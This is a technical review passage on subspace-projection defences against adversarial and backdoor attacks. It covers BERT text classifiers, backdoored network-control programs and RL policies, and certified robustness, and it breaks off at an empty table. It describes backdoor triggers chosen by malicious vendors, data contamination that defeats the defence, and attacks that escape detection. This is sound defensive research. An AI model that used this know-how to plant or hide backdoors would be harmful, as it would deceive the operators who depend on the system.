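A network that has undergone neural collapse can still be attacked. Papyan and colleagues reported that robustness improved as collapse progressed, but Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, reduced the accuracy of collapsed networks to zero. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. Random noise of similar size barely changed the arrangement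 of the features, but the attack moved them from their own class's cluster to one near another class, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". When they grouped the attacked images by predicted class, each group's average feature vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of that class, though its length varied.

A shift from one class mean to another lies in the clean subspace, so projection would presumably leave most of it in place. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that most adversarial examples on CIFAR had features in well-populated parts of the wrong class. In the experiments of Su and colleagues, individual features scattered around the new means. A projection might remove some of that scatter, but it would not bring the features back to the right class.

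Earlier layers looked more promising. Su and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean at each layer, and in the early layers this simple rule was still right on about 40% of the adversarial images that fooled the full network. The attack had evidently not yet moved the features of those images to another class. A projection there might have more correct class information to preserve, although later layers could amplify any perturbation that remains.

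Adversarial training changed where the perturbed features ended up, so that clean and perturbed training images collapsed onto the same class means, with more scatter for the perturbed ones. However, TRADES, another robust training method, produced no such collapse, so robust classification does not require it.

### How far fine-tuned BERT fits the theory

Most of this evidence comes from image networks trained for hundreds of epochs. Developers usually build text classifiers by fine-tuning a pre-trained model such as BERT for only a few epochs.

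Collapse may not happen that quickly. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tracked the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between classes, using BERT on two text datasets and a residual network on two image datasets. They saw no strong evidence of collapse after the usual number of training steps or after more than three times as many. But their BERT feature vectors contained 98,304 or 168,960 numbers, 128 or 220 times BERT's usual 768, so they appear to have measured the outputs for every token together. The single vector that the head receives could behave differently.

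*IsoBN* (Zhou, Lin and Ren, 2020) reports that the head's weights barely change during fine-tuning. It compares the final weights with the random starting weights for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. For RoBERTa on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.9997. The comparison covered only the ten directions along which the features vary most, but weights along the other directions should change even less, because the training features are smaller there.

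A projection defence would work very well with a head that keeps its random weights. The head's weight vector w, like any random direction, would lie almost entirely outside a two-dimensional clean subspace, so ‖w‖/‖Pw‖ would be about 20. If the projection left the clean score intact, an attacker would need a feature change roughly 20 times as long as without the projection.

That figure is probably too optimistic, because the features can adapt to the head. In a two-class task, the gradient of the loss pushes the features of one class along w and those of the other in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning may therefore turn the main direction of clean features towards w, even if w stays fixed. Computing (I − P)w for a fine-tuned classifier would test this directly.

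Other measurements show that BERT's features do become simpler. Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, fine-tuned BERT on three text datasets and then trained new linear classifiers on only five principal components of its features. Compared with using all components, accuracy fell by 0.004 percentage points on IMDB reviews, 0.35 on AG News (news stories in four topics) and 1.05 on DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories). They had computed the components from Wikipedia sentences rather than from the task's own data.

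Matton and de Oliveira also compared the variance along each principal direction before and after fine-tuning. The share of variance held steady or grew along the first direction for IMDB, the first four for AG News and the first 13 for DBpedia. Under complete neural collapse, these counts would be one, three and 13. Fine-tuned BERT features therefore seem to concentrate in about as many dimensions as neural collapse would leave, even if the features within each class remain spread out.

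These results explain why a defender can discard nearly all of BERT's dimensions and keep its accuracy. They don't show whether the original head would work as well, because the reduced features were tested with new classifiers.

### Projecting BERT's features

Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed projection on a text classifier. They took the first p principal directions of clean BERT features on SST-2, projected the features of adversarial sentences onto them, and plotted accuracy with and without the TextFooler attack for different values of p. Accuracy without the attack was high even when p was small, as the results of Matton and de Oliveira would suggest. Projection onto a low-dimensional clean subspace also improved accuracy under attack, but did not completely remove the attack's effect.

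As a comparison, Zheng and colleagues projected onto an adversarial subspace, which did not improve robustness. Reducing the number of dimensions was therefore not enough by itself, and the choice of directions mattered.

If w had been inside the clean subspace and the head had stayed fixed, projection could not have changed any prediction, so there would have been no improvement. BERT's head therefore presumably responds to directions outside the leading few, as the findings of Zhou and colleagues would suggest.

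The paper is unclear about details that matter for judging the improvement as a defence, most importantly whether TextFooler attacked the projected model or the original one. Its formula applies the projector to the features of existing adversarial examples, which suggests that the attack ran before the projection was added. TextFooler stops once the model's answer changes, so its sentences probably end up only just across the decision boundary, where a small change in the score can restore the right answer. An attack on the projected model would have kept replacing words until the projected features crossed the boundary too.

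It is also unclear whether the head was the original or a new one trained on projected features. If it was new, the comparison would mix the effects of projection and retraining.

Zheng and colleagues subtract the mean of the clean features before computing the principal directions, but their projection formula neither subtracts a mean nor adds one back. If they applied it to raw features, the score gap between a given pair of classes would shift by the same constant for every input, favouring one class over the other.

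They also found that a projection with p = 2 brought the unusually large adversarial features much closer in size to the clean ones, and they liken the projector to a noise filter. But almost any projection of this kind should narrow the gap. Even a random perturbation would shrink to about 5% of its length, whether or not the discarded part was related to the error. Changes in the scores would be better evidence that the projector filters out what causes the error.

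### Backdoor triggers in radio telemetry

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests the same algebra in more detail on mobile networks. It protects control programs that outside vendors supply to network operators. These programs use measurements such as data rates, error rates and signal strength to decide how to manage the network. A malicious vendor can train a program to behave well until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the measurements, and then to take a harmful action. This is called a backdoor attack. Unlike in the attacks on BERT, the attacker controls the training and can choose the trigger.

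Uddin and colleagues' defence projects the program's input and leaves the vendor's program unchanged. Each input holds 20 time steps of eight measurements, or 160 numbers. They project it onto a 20-dimensional clean subspace, computed from 2,048 trigger-free inputs, and then restore the mean.

They measured success by how much of the lost performance the defence restored, where 0% means no better than the undefended program under attack and 100% means as good as normal operation. This standard is easy in one respect, because the program chooses between a normal action and a harmful one, and the normal action is always right. A filter that replaced every input with the clean average would presumably also reach 100%, so the measure cannot show whether the projection keeps the information a more demanding task would need.

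The main experiment used triggers from four known backdoor attacks, with the part inside the clean subspace removed. Projection restored 100% of the performance in all four cases, even with only eight clean samples. The projector is mathematically guaranteed to remove such triggers, so this result mostly confirms that the estimated subspace was good enough. The defence also inherits a bound on performance loss from earlier work by Bharti and colleagues, which likewise assumes that triggers lie outside the subspace.

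In the more informative experiment, Uddin and colleagues computed the off-subspace fraction of each complete trigger. They call it an energy fraction, but their formula is a ratio of lengths, so a value of 67.4% corresponds to 45% of the squared length. The table also includes the share of each trigger's length that would remain after projection, calculated from their figures, and the results of an alternative defence.

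| Attack | Off-subspace fraction | Length left after projection | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% | 100% |

Recovery rises with the off-subspace fraction, as the algebra suggests. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the fraction is the only predictor of recovery, but four data points are too few to support that. Even if the two quantities were unrelated, four data points would rank in the same order on both one time in 24. The attacks also differ in other ways. BadRL, the only one that the projection defeated, did less than half as much damage as the others to the undefended program. Recovery for SleeperNets is 22.1% in two of the paper's comparisons but 7.5% in another that appears to use the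 same defence, so the individual figures may be quite uncertain.

There are no results between 67.4% and 98.5%, the range where they would be most useful. The fraction also doesn't measure how strongly the program responds to the part of the trigger that survives. Two triggers with the same fraction could have very different effects if one survives along a direction that the program ignores.

The clean subspace has to be computed from clean data. When Uddin and colleagues repeated the test with a subspace computed from data in which 10% of the inputs carried the trigger, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero. This happens because the trigger adds variance to the data. If a share q of the inputs are shifted by the same vector of length t, the variance along that vector grows by q(1 − q)t², or 0.09t² for a share of 10%. Once this exceeds the variance of the weakest direction in the clean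 subspace, PCA tends to replace that direction with the trigger's, and the projector then preserves the trigger.

The figures for the other attacks were already low, so they could not fall much. TrojDRL stayed at zero, SleeperNets went from 7.5% to 6.7%, and Q-Incept rose from zero to 33%. The contaminated subspace may have happened to exclude more of the Q-Incept trigger, but a defender could not rely on that.

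Measuring how much projection removes from an input is also a way to detect attacks. Uddin and colleagues raise an alarm when the discarded part of an input is longer than that of 99% of clean inputs. For triggers confined to the discarded directions, the probability that a triggered input had a longer discarded part than a clean one was between 98% and 100%. For the complete TrojDRL, Q-Incept and SleeperNets triggers, it was between 52% and 62%, where 50% is chance. Some triggered inputs had shorter discarded parts than clean ones, which can happen when the trigger cancels some of the normal fluctuation outside the subspace. The detector therefore tends to fail on the same attacks as the defence, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the projection has worked.

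A small neural network using features such as the ratios between measurements separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly for all four attacks, so the triggers were easy to recognise without the projection. But unlike the projection, which needs only clean data, such a classifier is trained on examples of the triggers, and a defender facing a new attack would not have these.

The autoencoder in the table also needs only clean data. It is a neural network that compresses each input to 24 numbers and then reconstructs it. Uddin and colleagues added noise to clean inputs and trained it to restore the originals. It recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the lost performance. The linear subspace has nearly as many dimensions (20), so the autoencoder's advantage probably comes from its ability to follow a curved surface. It can learn to correct implausible combinations that a linear projector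 would let through, such as a high data rate with a very weak signal. It loses some detail, with an average squared error of 0.124 on measurements scaled to have a variance of one.

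## What can be proved about a projection

The recovery figures for the radio triggers cover only the four attacks that Uddin and colleagues tried, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation in a stated set can change the prediction for a given input. To certify a projection defence, one must bound how far an attacker can move the projected point and show that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within that distance.

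### How far an attacker can move the projected point

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, measure this movement with an operator norm:

$$\|P\|_{q\to 2} = \max_{\|\delta\|_q \le 1} \|P\delta\|_2 .$$

If an attacker can add any perturbation δ whose ℓq norm is at most ε, the projected point moves by Pδ, whose Euclidean length is at most ε‖P‖q→2. Here ‖P‖q→2 is the largest Euclidean length of Pv over all v with ℓq norm at most 1. At least one allowed perturbation reaches this limit. Because P is linear, the limit is the same at every input.

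For an ℓ2 budget, the projector's norm is 1 regardless of how many dimensions it keeps. A perturbation inside the subspace keeps its full length, so projection never reduces the worst-case ℓ2 movement, and any certified gain has to come from the classifier that follows it.

An ℓ∞ attacker can move the projected point much farther. Suppose the subspace is the line along a unit vector v. The attacker changes each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of v's entry there, which moves the projected point by ε‖v‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. This distance is ε if v involves only one pixel and grows to ε√n, the largest possible for any projector, if v is spread evenly over all n pixels, so that each entry has magnitude 1/√n.

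For a larger subspace, the operator norm equals the largest ℓ1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace, so one direction spread across many coordinates is enough to make the norm large. The norm is also at least √p for a p-dimensional subspace, because the projection of a random pattern of +1s and −1s has an average squared length of p, and at least one pattern must match or exceed that average. Keeping fewer dimensions reduces this lower bound but doesn't guarantee a small norm.

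Ordinary PCA ignores all of this, so Awasthi and colleagues add a constraint to it. With one input per column of the data matrix A, their robust PCA problem is

$$\min_P \|A - PA\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{rank} P \le p, \quad \|P\|_{q\to 2} \le \kappa .$$

For ℓ∞ and a single direction, this amounts to finding the unit vector v with ‖v‖₁ ≤ κ along which the data have the greatest variance. This is a version of sparse PCA, which looks for principal directions with few non-zero entries.

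Ordinary PCA is easy to compute, but Awasthi and colleagues prove that solving the robust problem exactly is intractable under the small set expansion hypothesis, an assumption from complexity theory. Even checking whether a given projector meets the constraint is NP-hard.

Their algorithm can get close, though. If some projector of rank p and norm κ loses a certain share of the data's squared length, the algorithm finds a projector of rank at most p that loses at most three times that share. Its norm is at most κ times a constant that does not depend on the number of dimensions. The algorithm first lets each direction be partly kept, which turns the search into a convex problem, and then fully keeps the directions that the solution mostly keeps.

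The paper also covers training data in which an attacker has slightly changed every input. For inputs of length one, an attacker who can alter every coordinate by about 1/√n can overwhelm the data and mislead ordinary PCA. The robust version tolerates changes of up to roughly 1/κ, ignoring constants. The contamination that defeated the radio defence instead consisted of large changes to a few inputs.

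How small the norm can be for real images has to be measured. Awasthi and colleagues projected each 1,024-value colour channel of CIFAR-10 images onto 200 dimensions. The projectors kept more than 99% of the signal and had ℓ∞ norms between 19 and 21. The worst possible norm is 32, and no projection onto a 200-dimensional subspace can have a norm below 14.1.

These figures apply to images written in the discrete cosine transform (DCT) basis, which describes an image by the strengths of its spatial frequencies. The attacker's budget therefore limits the change to each frequency, not to each pixel. The result would probably be much worse in the pixel basis. Photographs vary greatly in overall brightness, so a subspace that holds most of the signal should nearly contain the uniform image. That image has a single nonzero coefficient in the DCT basis, but in the pixel basis it is spread evenly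 over all 1,024 pixels, which gives the maximum norm of 32.

### Exact certificates for linear classifiers

Limiting the movement doesn't protect an input that is close to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how large a perturbation an input tolerates. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, consider a two-class model with the score $u^\top W x + b$. The rows of W are the kept directions, and u holds the head's weights on the projected coordinates. The margin m(x) is the score, with its sign chosen so that the margin is positive when the classification is correct.

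A perturbation δ changes the score by $(W^\top u)^\top \delta$. The vector $W^\top u$ lists the total weight that the model puts on each pixel. An ℓ∞ attacker pushes every pixel in the harmful direction, and an ℓ2 attacker moves along the weight vector, so the certified radii are

$$\varepsilon_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_1}, \qquad \varepsilon_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2}.$$

With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the score gap between the predicted class and each rival.

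Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse PCA increases both radii because setting most entries of W to zero shrinks its columns and therefore both norms. A single component with u = 1 is enough to test this. If a component of length one is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, its entries are 1/28 and its ℓ1 norm is 28. If it is spread evenly over 39 pixels, about 5% of them, its ℓ1 norm is about 6.2. The ℓ2 norm is 1 in both cases. For the same margin, sparsity therefore makes the ℓ∞ radius 4.5 times as large and leaves the ℓ2 radius unchanged.

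The ℓ2 argument also fails when there are several components. Steunou and colleagues define sparse PCA with rows of length one, so the squared entries of W add up to the number of components, and zeros in some columns mean larger entries in others. Their bound on the ℓ2 norm uses the largest singular value of W, which is 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for any other matrix with rows of length one. Sparsity therefore cannot improve the bound.

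The margin also matters. In the one-component example, the sparse component has a larger ℓ∞ radius than the component that uses every pixel, as long as the sparse component's margin is more than 22% of the other's. It would need a larger margin than the other component to have a larger ℓ2 radius.

Their experiments use a small non-linear network, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, after the projection. They compared ordinary and sparse PCA with 100 to 200 components on MNIST, keeping about 5% of the weights in each sparse component. They also used greyscale CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The white-box attacks were a single gradient step, PGD with 40 steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, and a 20-step attack with momentum. They also used the Square Attack, a black-box method that alters random square patches, with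 5,000 queries. Perturbation budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.20.

Sparse PCA did better than ordinary PCA throughout. Under the single-step attack on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider under the iterative attacks. Sparse PCA also did much better on the aeroplanes and frogs. Under the Square Attack, its advantage was slight.

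The ℓ∞ results agree with the calculation. Sparse PCA also helped under ℓ2, most clearly on the aeroplanes and frogs, but the norms of W do not explain this improvement. Larger margins or a less sensitive network could. The ℓ2 tests were much milder, since an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 limits the perturbation to length 0.2, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on MNIST allows a length of 5.6.

None of these accuracies is certified, because the exact radii hold only for linear heads. For a non-linear head, Steunou and colleagues use its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. The product of this constant, the operator norm of W and the perturbation budget is an upper bound on how far the outputs can move. A smaller norm for W does not guarantee a smaller bound, because training may produce a more sensitive head behind that projection.

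### Adding noise inside the subspace

Randomized smoothing avoids having to analyse the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and return the class that the network predicts most often. If the most common class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

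$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images against ℓ2 perturbations shorter than 0.5.

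More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides the image. Confining the noise to a subspace eases this conflict. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* that noise in n dimensions has a typical length of σ√n, compared with σ√p in a p-dimensional subspace. If the image lies almost entirely in the subspace, σ can therefore grow by a factor of up to √(n/p) before the noise hides the image to the same degree. The network needs only an added fixed linear layer at the front, because adding noise to the whole image and then projecting gives the same result as adding it inside the subspace.

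The projection kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, which allows 2.26 times as much noise as the standard method. The best results came with about half that factor, or only 13% more noise than the standard method. At that setting, the noise vector reaching the network is half as long as in the standard method, which may matter as much as the slightly larger σ. On CIFAR-10, the method certified at least 35% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, with about 65% clean accuracy. An earlier method that combined smoothing with adversarial training reached the same certified accuracy with about 50% clean accuracy. The earlier method was better at very small radii, because the projection slightly reduces accuracy.

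Dividing the radius by an operator norm converts these ℓ2 certificates into ℓ∞ ones. Without a projection, the norm is √n, which is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a model that begins with a projection, it is the projector's norm, which a sparse PCA method reduced to 30.2, so the same ℓ2 radius yields an ℓ∞ radius 1.8 times as large. Both ℓ∞ radii again refer to the DCT basis. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues defend this choice of basis by showing that a large change to one frequency can be visible even when no pixel changes by more than 0.09. Their certificates still don't apply directly to the standard pixel budget of 8/255.

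Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use much the same design but describe the protected region more fully. If smoothing inside the subspace gives a radius R, the prediction is certain to stay the same for every perturbation in

$$\{\delta : \|P\delta\|_2 \le R\}.$$

The discarded part of δ does not appear in the condition, so it can be arbitrarily large. The certified region is a ball inside the subspace, extended infinitely along every discarded direction. With three input dimensions and a two-dimensional subspace, it is an infinitely long cylinder. The region contains the full ℓ2 ball of radius R, so the certificate is at least as strong as an ℓ2 certificate of the same radius.

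This extra protection is useful only if networks are vulnerable along the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on networks trained with light noise and no projection. They restricted PGD to the trailing principal components, which account for the last 1% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and the last 5% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With roughly four times the ℓ∞ budget, the restricted attack succeeded about as often as ordinary PGD. It was much more effective than random noise of the same size, and people could still easily recognise the images.

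So ordinary networks do respond to directions that carry almost no information about clean images, but an attacker restricted to those directions needs about four times the perturbation budget of one who can use every direction. That factor may be too high, because the restricted attack took a lot of compute and ran for only five steps, compared with 40 for ordinary PGD.

### Certified volume

The certified region has no single radius, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods by volume. They count only the part of the region that lies within the set of valid images, which is a cube of volume one. They kept 450 of 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. The table gives the clean accuracy and median certified volume for their method, for standard smoothing, and for ANCER, a method that fits an ellipsoid around each image. They ran ANCER in a form that overstates what it can certify.

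| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ | 91.4% | 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ |
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ | 92.6% | 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ |
| ANCER | 87.4% | 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ | 91.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰³¹ |

On CIFAR-10, the projection lowers accuracy by two percentage points and multiplies the certified volume by 10¹²⁰² compared with standard smoothing. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by about 10⁹²⁵, so a ball would need only 2.5 times the radius for its volume to grow by a factor of 10¹²⁰².

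Pfrommer and colleagues found that the certified radii inside the subspace were very similar to those of standard smoothing, and they attribute the extra certified volume to the discarded directions. An attacker looks for the weakest directions rather than choosing a perturbation at random, and the certified distance in those directions has hardly changed.

The reported volume is a poor guide to that distance because of how it is calculated. An exact calculation is too difficult, so the paper uses a lower bound that never uses a radius above p/(2d), where p is the number of dimensions kept and d is the number of input dimensions. When 450 of 3,072 dimensions are kept, the cap is 0.073. The median volume for standard smoothing corresponds to a radius of about 0.5, so the projected radii are presumably well above the cap. If they all fell from 0.5 to 0.073, the reported volume would not change.

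A small experiment in their appendix is more informative. They attacked both kinds of smoothed model on 500 CIFAR-10 images and limited the length of the perturbation inside the subspace. The table shows accuracy under attack for three overall ℓ∞ budgets.

| Longest perturbation allowed inside the subspace | Standard, 8/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Standard, 32/255 | Projected, all three budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
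| 0 | 76% | 71% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 28% | 20% | 35% |

For a given perturbation length inside the subspace, the projected model's accuracy does not depend on the attacker's overall budget, as the proof requires. Its advantage is large when the budget is large and most of the perturbation must lie outside the subspace. But its accuracy drops from 79% to 35% when the attacker is allowed one more unit of length inside the subspace. The two models' accuracies then differ by only one percentage point at the standard budget of 8/255. That budget allows a total perturbation length of up to 1.74, so an unrestricted attacker might reduce accuracy further.

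Later work has tried to enlarge the radius. The upper limit on the ℓ2 radius of standard smoothing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits an image into two smaller ones with m and n pixels, where m + n = d, and smooths each separately. The upper limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n, which is 2.8 times the standard limit when the two halves are equal. The actual radius may be well below this limit. The certificate covers an ordinary ball around the original image, so it protects every direction equally. The method relies on smaller images rather than discarded directions, since the two halves together have as many pixels as the original.

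### A guarantee against backdoor triggers

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of result, about an agent's long-run performance. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The policy's value is the expected total reward, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below one.

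Their defender has obtained a policy with a hidden trigger and cannot afford to retrain it. The defender instead projects each observed state onto the clean subspace, as Uddin and colleagues later did with radio telemetry. In the form that Uddin and colleagues give, the bound is

$$V^* - V \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>p} \lambda_i} \;+\; \epsilon_{\text{est}} .$$

Here V* is the value of the best policy without an attack, V is the value of the defended policy under attack, and λᵢ is the variance of clean states along the i-th principal direction. The last term covers the error from estimating the subspace with limited data.

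The proof needs several assumptions:

- The trigger lies entirely outside the clean subspace.
- The policy has a finite Lipschitz constant L.
- The states that the agent sees under attack have a bounded average length.
- The policy behaves optimally on clean states.

Under the first assumption, projection removes the trigger completely, so the only remaining harm comes from the part of the clean state that it also removes. The square root measures the typical length of that part. L limits how much losing it can change the policy's output, and the factor in γ accounts for errors that accumulate over time.

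The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, the value Uddin and colleagues used, and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward cannot exceed 100, while the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound is therefore informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. In the radio data, even an 80-dimensional subspace discarded an "energy" of 0.69. If that is the sum of the discarded variances, L would have to be below about 0.012, and the policy could hardly react to its input. A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action has no finite L, because it switches abruptly between actions.

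The bound on clean data is just as pessimistic. Bharti and colleagues prove that a number of clean interactions proportional to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where D is the number of state dimensions, is enough to come within ε of the best value. For 160 dimensions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 16 billion, ignoring the constant factor. Uddin and colleagues needed only eight clean samples to defeat triggers outside the subspace.

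The assumption about the trigger is the more serious limitation, because the attacker chooses the trigger. Some work on attacks also makes this assumption. For example, *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) restricts its triggers to directions outside the clean subspace.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) dropped the assumption and tested the defence on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out rows of tiles with a ball. Bharti and colleagues' trigger had been a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of the screen, and projection removed it. Vyas and colleagues instead used a missing tile, placed where the game's rules make a gap practically impossible.

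Projecting the screen did not improve the agent's performance under attack with the tile trigger, however many clean samples were used, and changing the number of dimensions made little difference. The main test of dimensions used 32,768 clean samples and up to 28,000 dimensions. Gaps in the wall are part of every normal game, so the clean subspace must presumably include the directions in which tiles disappear. A linear projector that keeps ordinary gaps will also keep a gap that should not be there.

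## A trained projection layer and its results on text classifiers

The projectors in these experiments and proofs were all computed from clean data and then fixed. Zheng and colleagues instead train theirs together with the rest of BERT.

### The layer and its losses

The layer sits between the extractor and the head. Its first linear map reduces the d features to r numbers, and its second expands those back to d:

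$$z = W_1 h(x) + b_1, \qquad \hat h(x) = W_2 z + b_2 .$$

The head receives the kept features ĥ(x) instead of h(x), and the layer discards the difference h(x) − ĥ(x). With d = 768 and r = 5, the two maps have 8,453 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda L_{\text{HSIC}}, \qquad L_{\text{recon}} = \|h(x) - \hat h(x)\|_2^2 .$$

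- The adversarial loss is the classification error on perturbed inputs, as in ordinary adversarial training.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared length of the discarded part. Zheng and colleagues write it for clean inputs. This matters because minimising it on attacked inputs would train the layer to preserve the perturbation.
- The last term, weighted by λ, penalises statistical dependence between the kept and discarded features.

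A developer can also replace the adversarial loss with the ordinary classification loss, so that training needs no adversarial examples.

The reconstruction loss trains the extractor as well as the projection layer. The extractor can reduce this loss by producing clean features that vary in only r dimensions, whereas a projector added after training cannot change the extractor's features. The loss may have a strong effect on the extractor, since it sums squared errors over 768 features with a weight of one and could easily exceed the classification loss early in training.

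As with a fixed projector, a developer could merge the trained layer into the head. With $M = W_2 W_1$, replacing each weight vector $w_c$ with $M^\top w_c$ and adjusting the constants would give exactly the same predictions without the layer. The defended model is therefore equivalent to an ordinary BERT classifier trained in an unusual way.

The bottleneck restricts which weights are possible only if r is very small. With C classes, the predictions depend on at most C − 1 directions in feature space, because only the gaps between scores matter. Any layer with r ≥ C − 1 can therefore reproduce every ordinary linear head. The experiments had at most four classes, so three dimensions would be enough, and Zheng and colleagues recommend five to ten. The protection must therefore come from how the losses shape the extractor and the weights during training. In particular, the reconstruction loss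 ties M to the directions that clean features use.

### Differences from PCA and autoencoders

If the features were fixed and the layer were trained only on the reconstruction loss, it would reproduce PCA. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the best product W₂W₁ is then the orthogonal projector onto the leading principal directions. W₁ and W₂ can still vary, since multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix G and W₂ by G⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged.

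In the full method, the features change during training and the other losses also affect M. Nothing forces M to satisfy M² = M and Mᵀ = M, the two conditions for an orthogonal projector. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose there are two features, clean inputs vary only along the first, and

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

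This layer reconstructs every clean feature vector (a, 0) perfectly for any value of c. But it turns a perturbation (p, q) into (p + cq, 0), so when c is not zero, a change outside the clean subspace leaks into the kept features. Neither the reconstruction loss nor the independence penalty discourages this leak on clean inputs, because the reconstruction is perfect and the discarded part is zero whatever the value of c. If clean features also varied slightly along the second direction, with variance s, the leak would add only c²s to the average reconstruction loss.

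A leak can weaken or strengthen a perturbation. With c = 1, the perturbation (−1, 1) disappears, whereas an orthogonal projector would leave (−1, 0). The perturbation (−1, −1) becomes (−2, 0), twice the shift an orthogonal projector would leave. Adversarial training could produce a value of c that cancels the perturbations common in training, but an attacker who knew c could reverse the sign of the second coordinate so that the leak adds to the shift. Zheng and colleagues do not report how close their trained M is to an orthogonal projector.

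They distinguish the layer from an autoencoder, which usually has non-linear maps and usually compresses the input rather than features that a network has already computed. The layer is still a linear autoencoder in the broad sense. Unlike the autoencoder that Uddin and colleagues used on radio measurements, it trains together with the classifier.

### Results on six datasets

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on BERT-base. In three of the datasets, IMDB, SST-2 and AG News, the model classifies a single text. The others contain pairs of texts. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, in MNLI whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and in QQP whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

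They mention five competing defences but name only four, besides ordinary fine-tuning:

- PGD is adversarial training with the perturbations applied to word vectors.
- FreeLB is a similar method that accumulates gradients over the steps of the search, which makes training cheaper.
- InfoBERT limits how much information the features carry about the input.
- RobustT removes some of BERT's weights, using an adversarial loss to choose which ones, and then retrains the rest.

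They used three attacks. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms. BERT-Attack, introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), finds replacements with a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words from their context. TextBugger also misspells words. According to *TextBugger* (2018), its altered texts fooled commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

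In the table, each cell under an attack gives three accuracies: ordinary fine-tuning, the best of the four competing defences, and the layer. All figures are percentages. Zheng and colleagues ran BERT-Attack on only three datasets.

| Dataset | Clean, fine-tuned | Clean, layer | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
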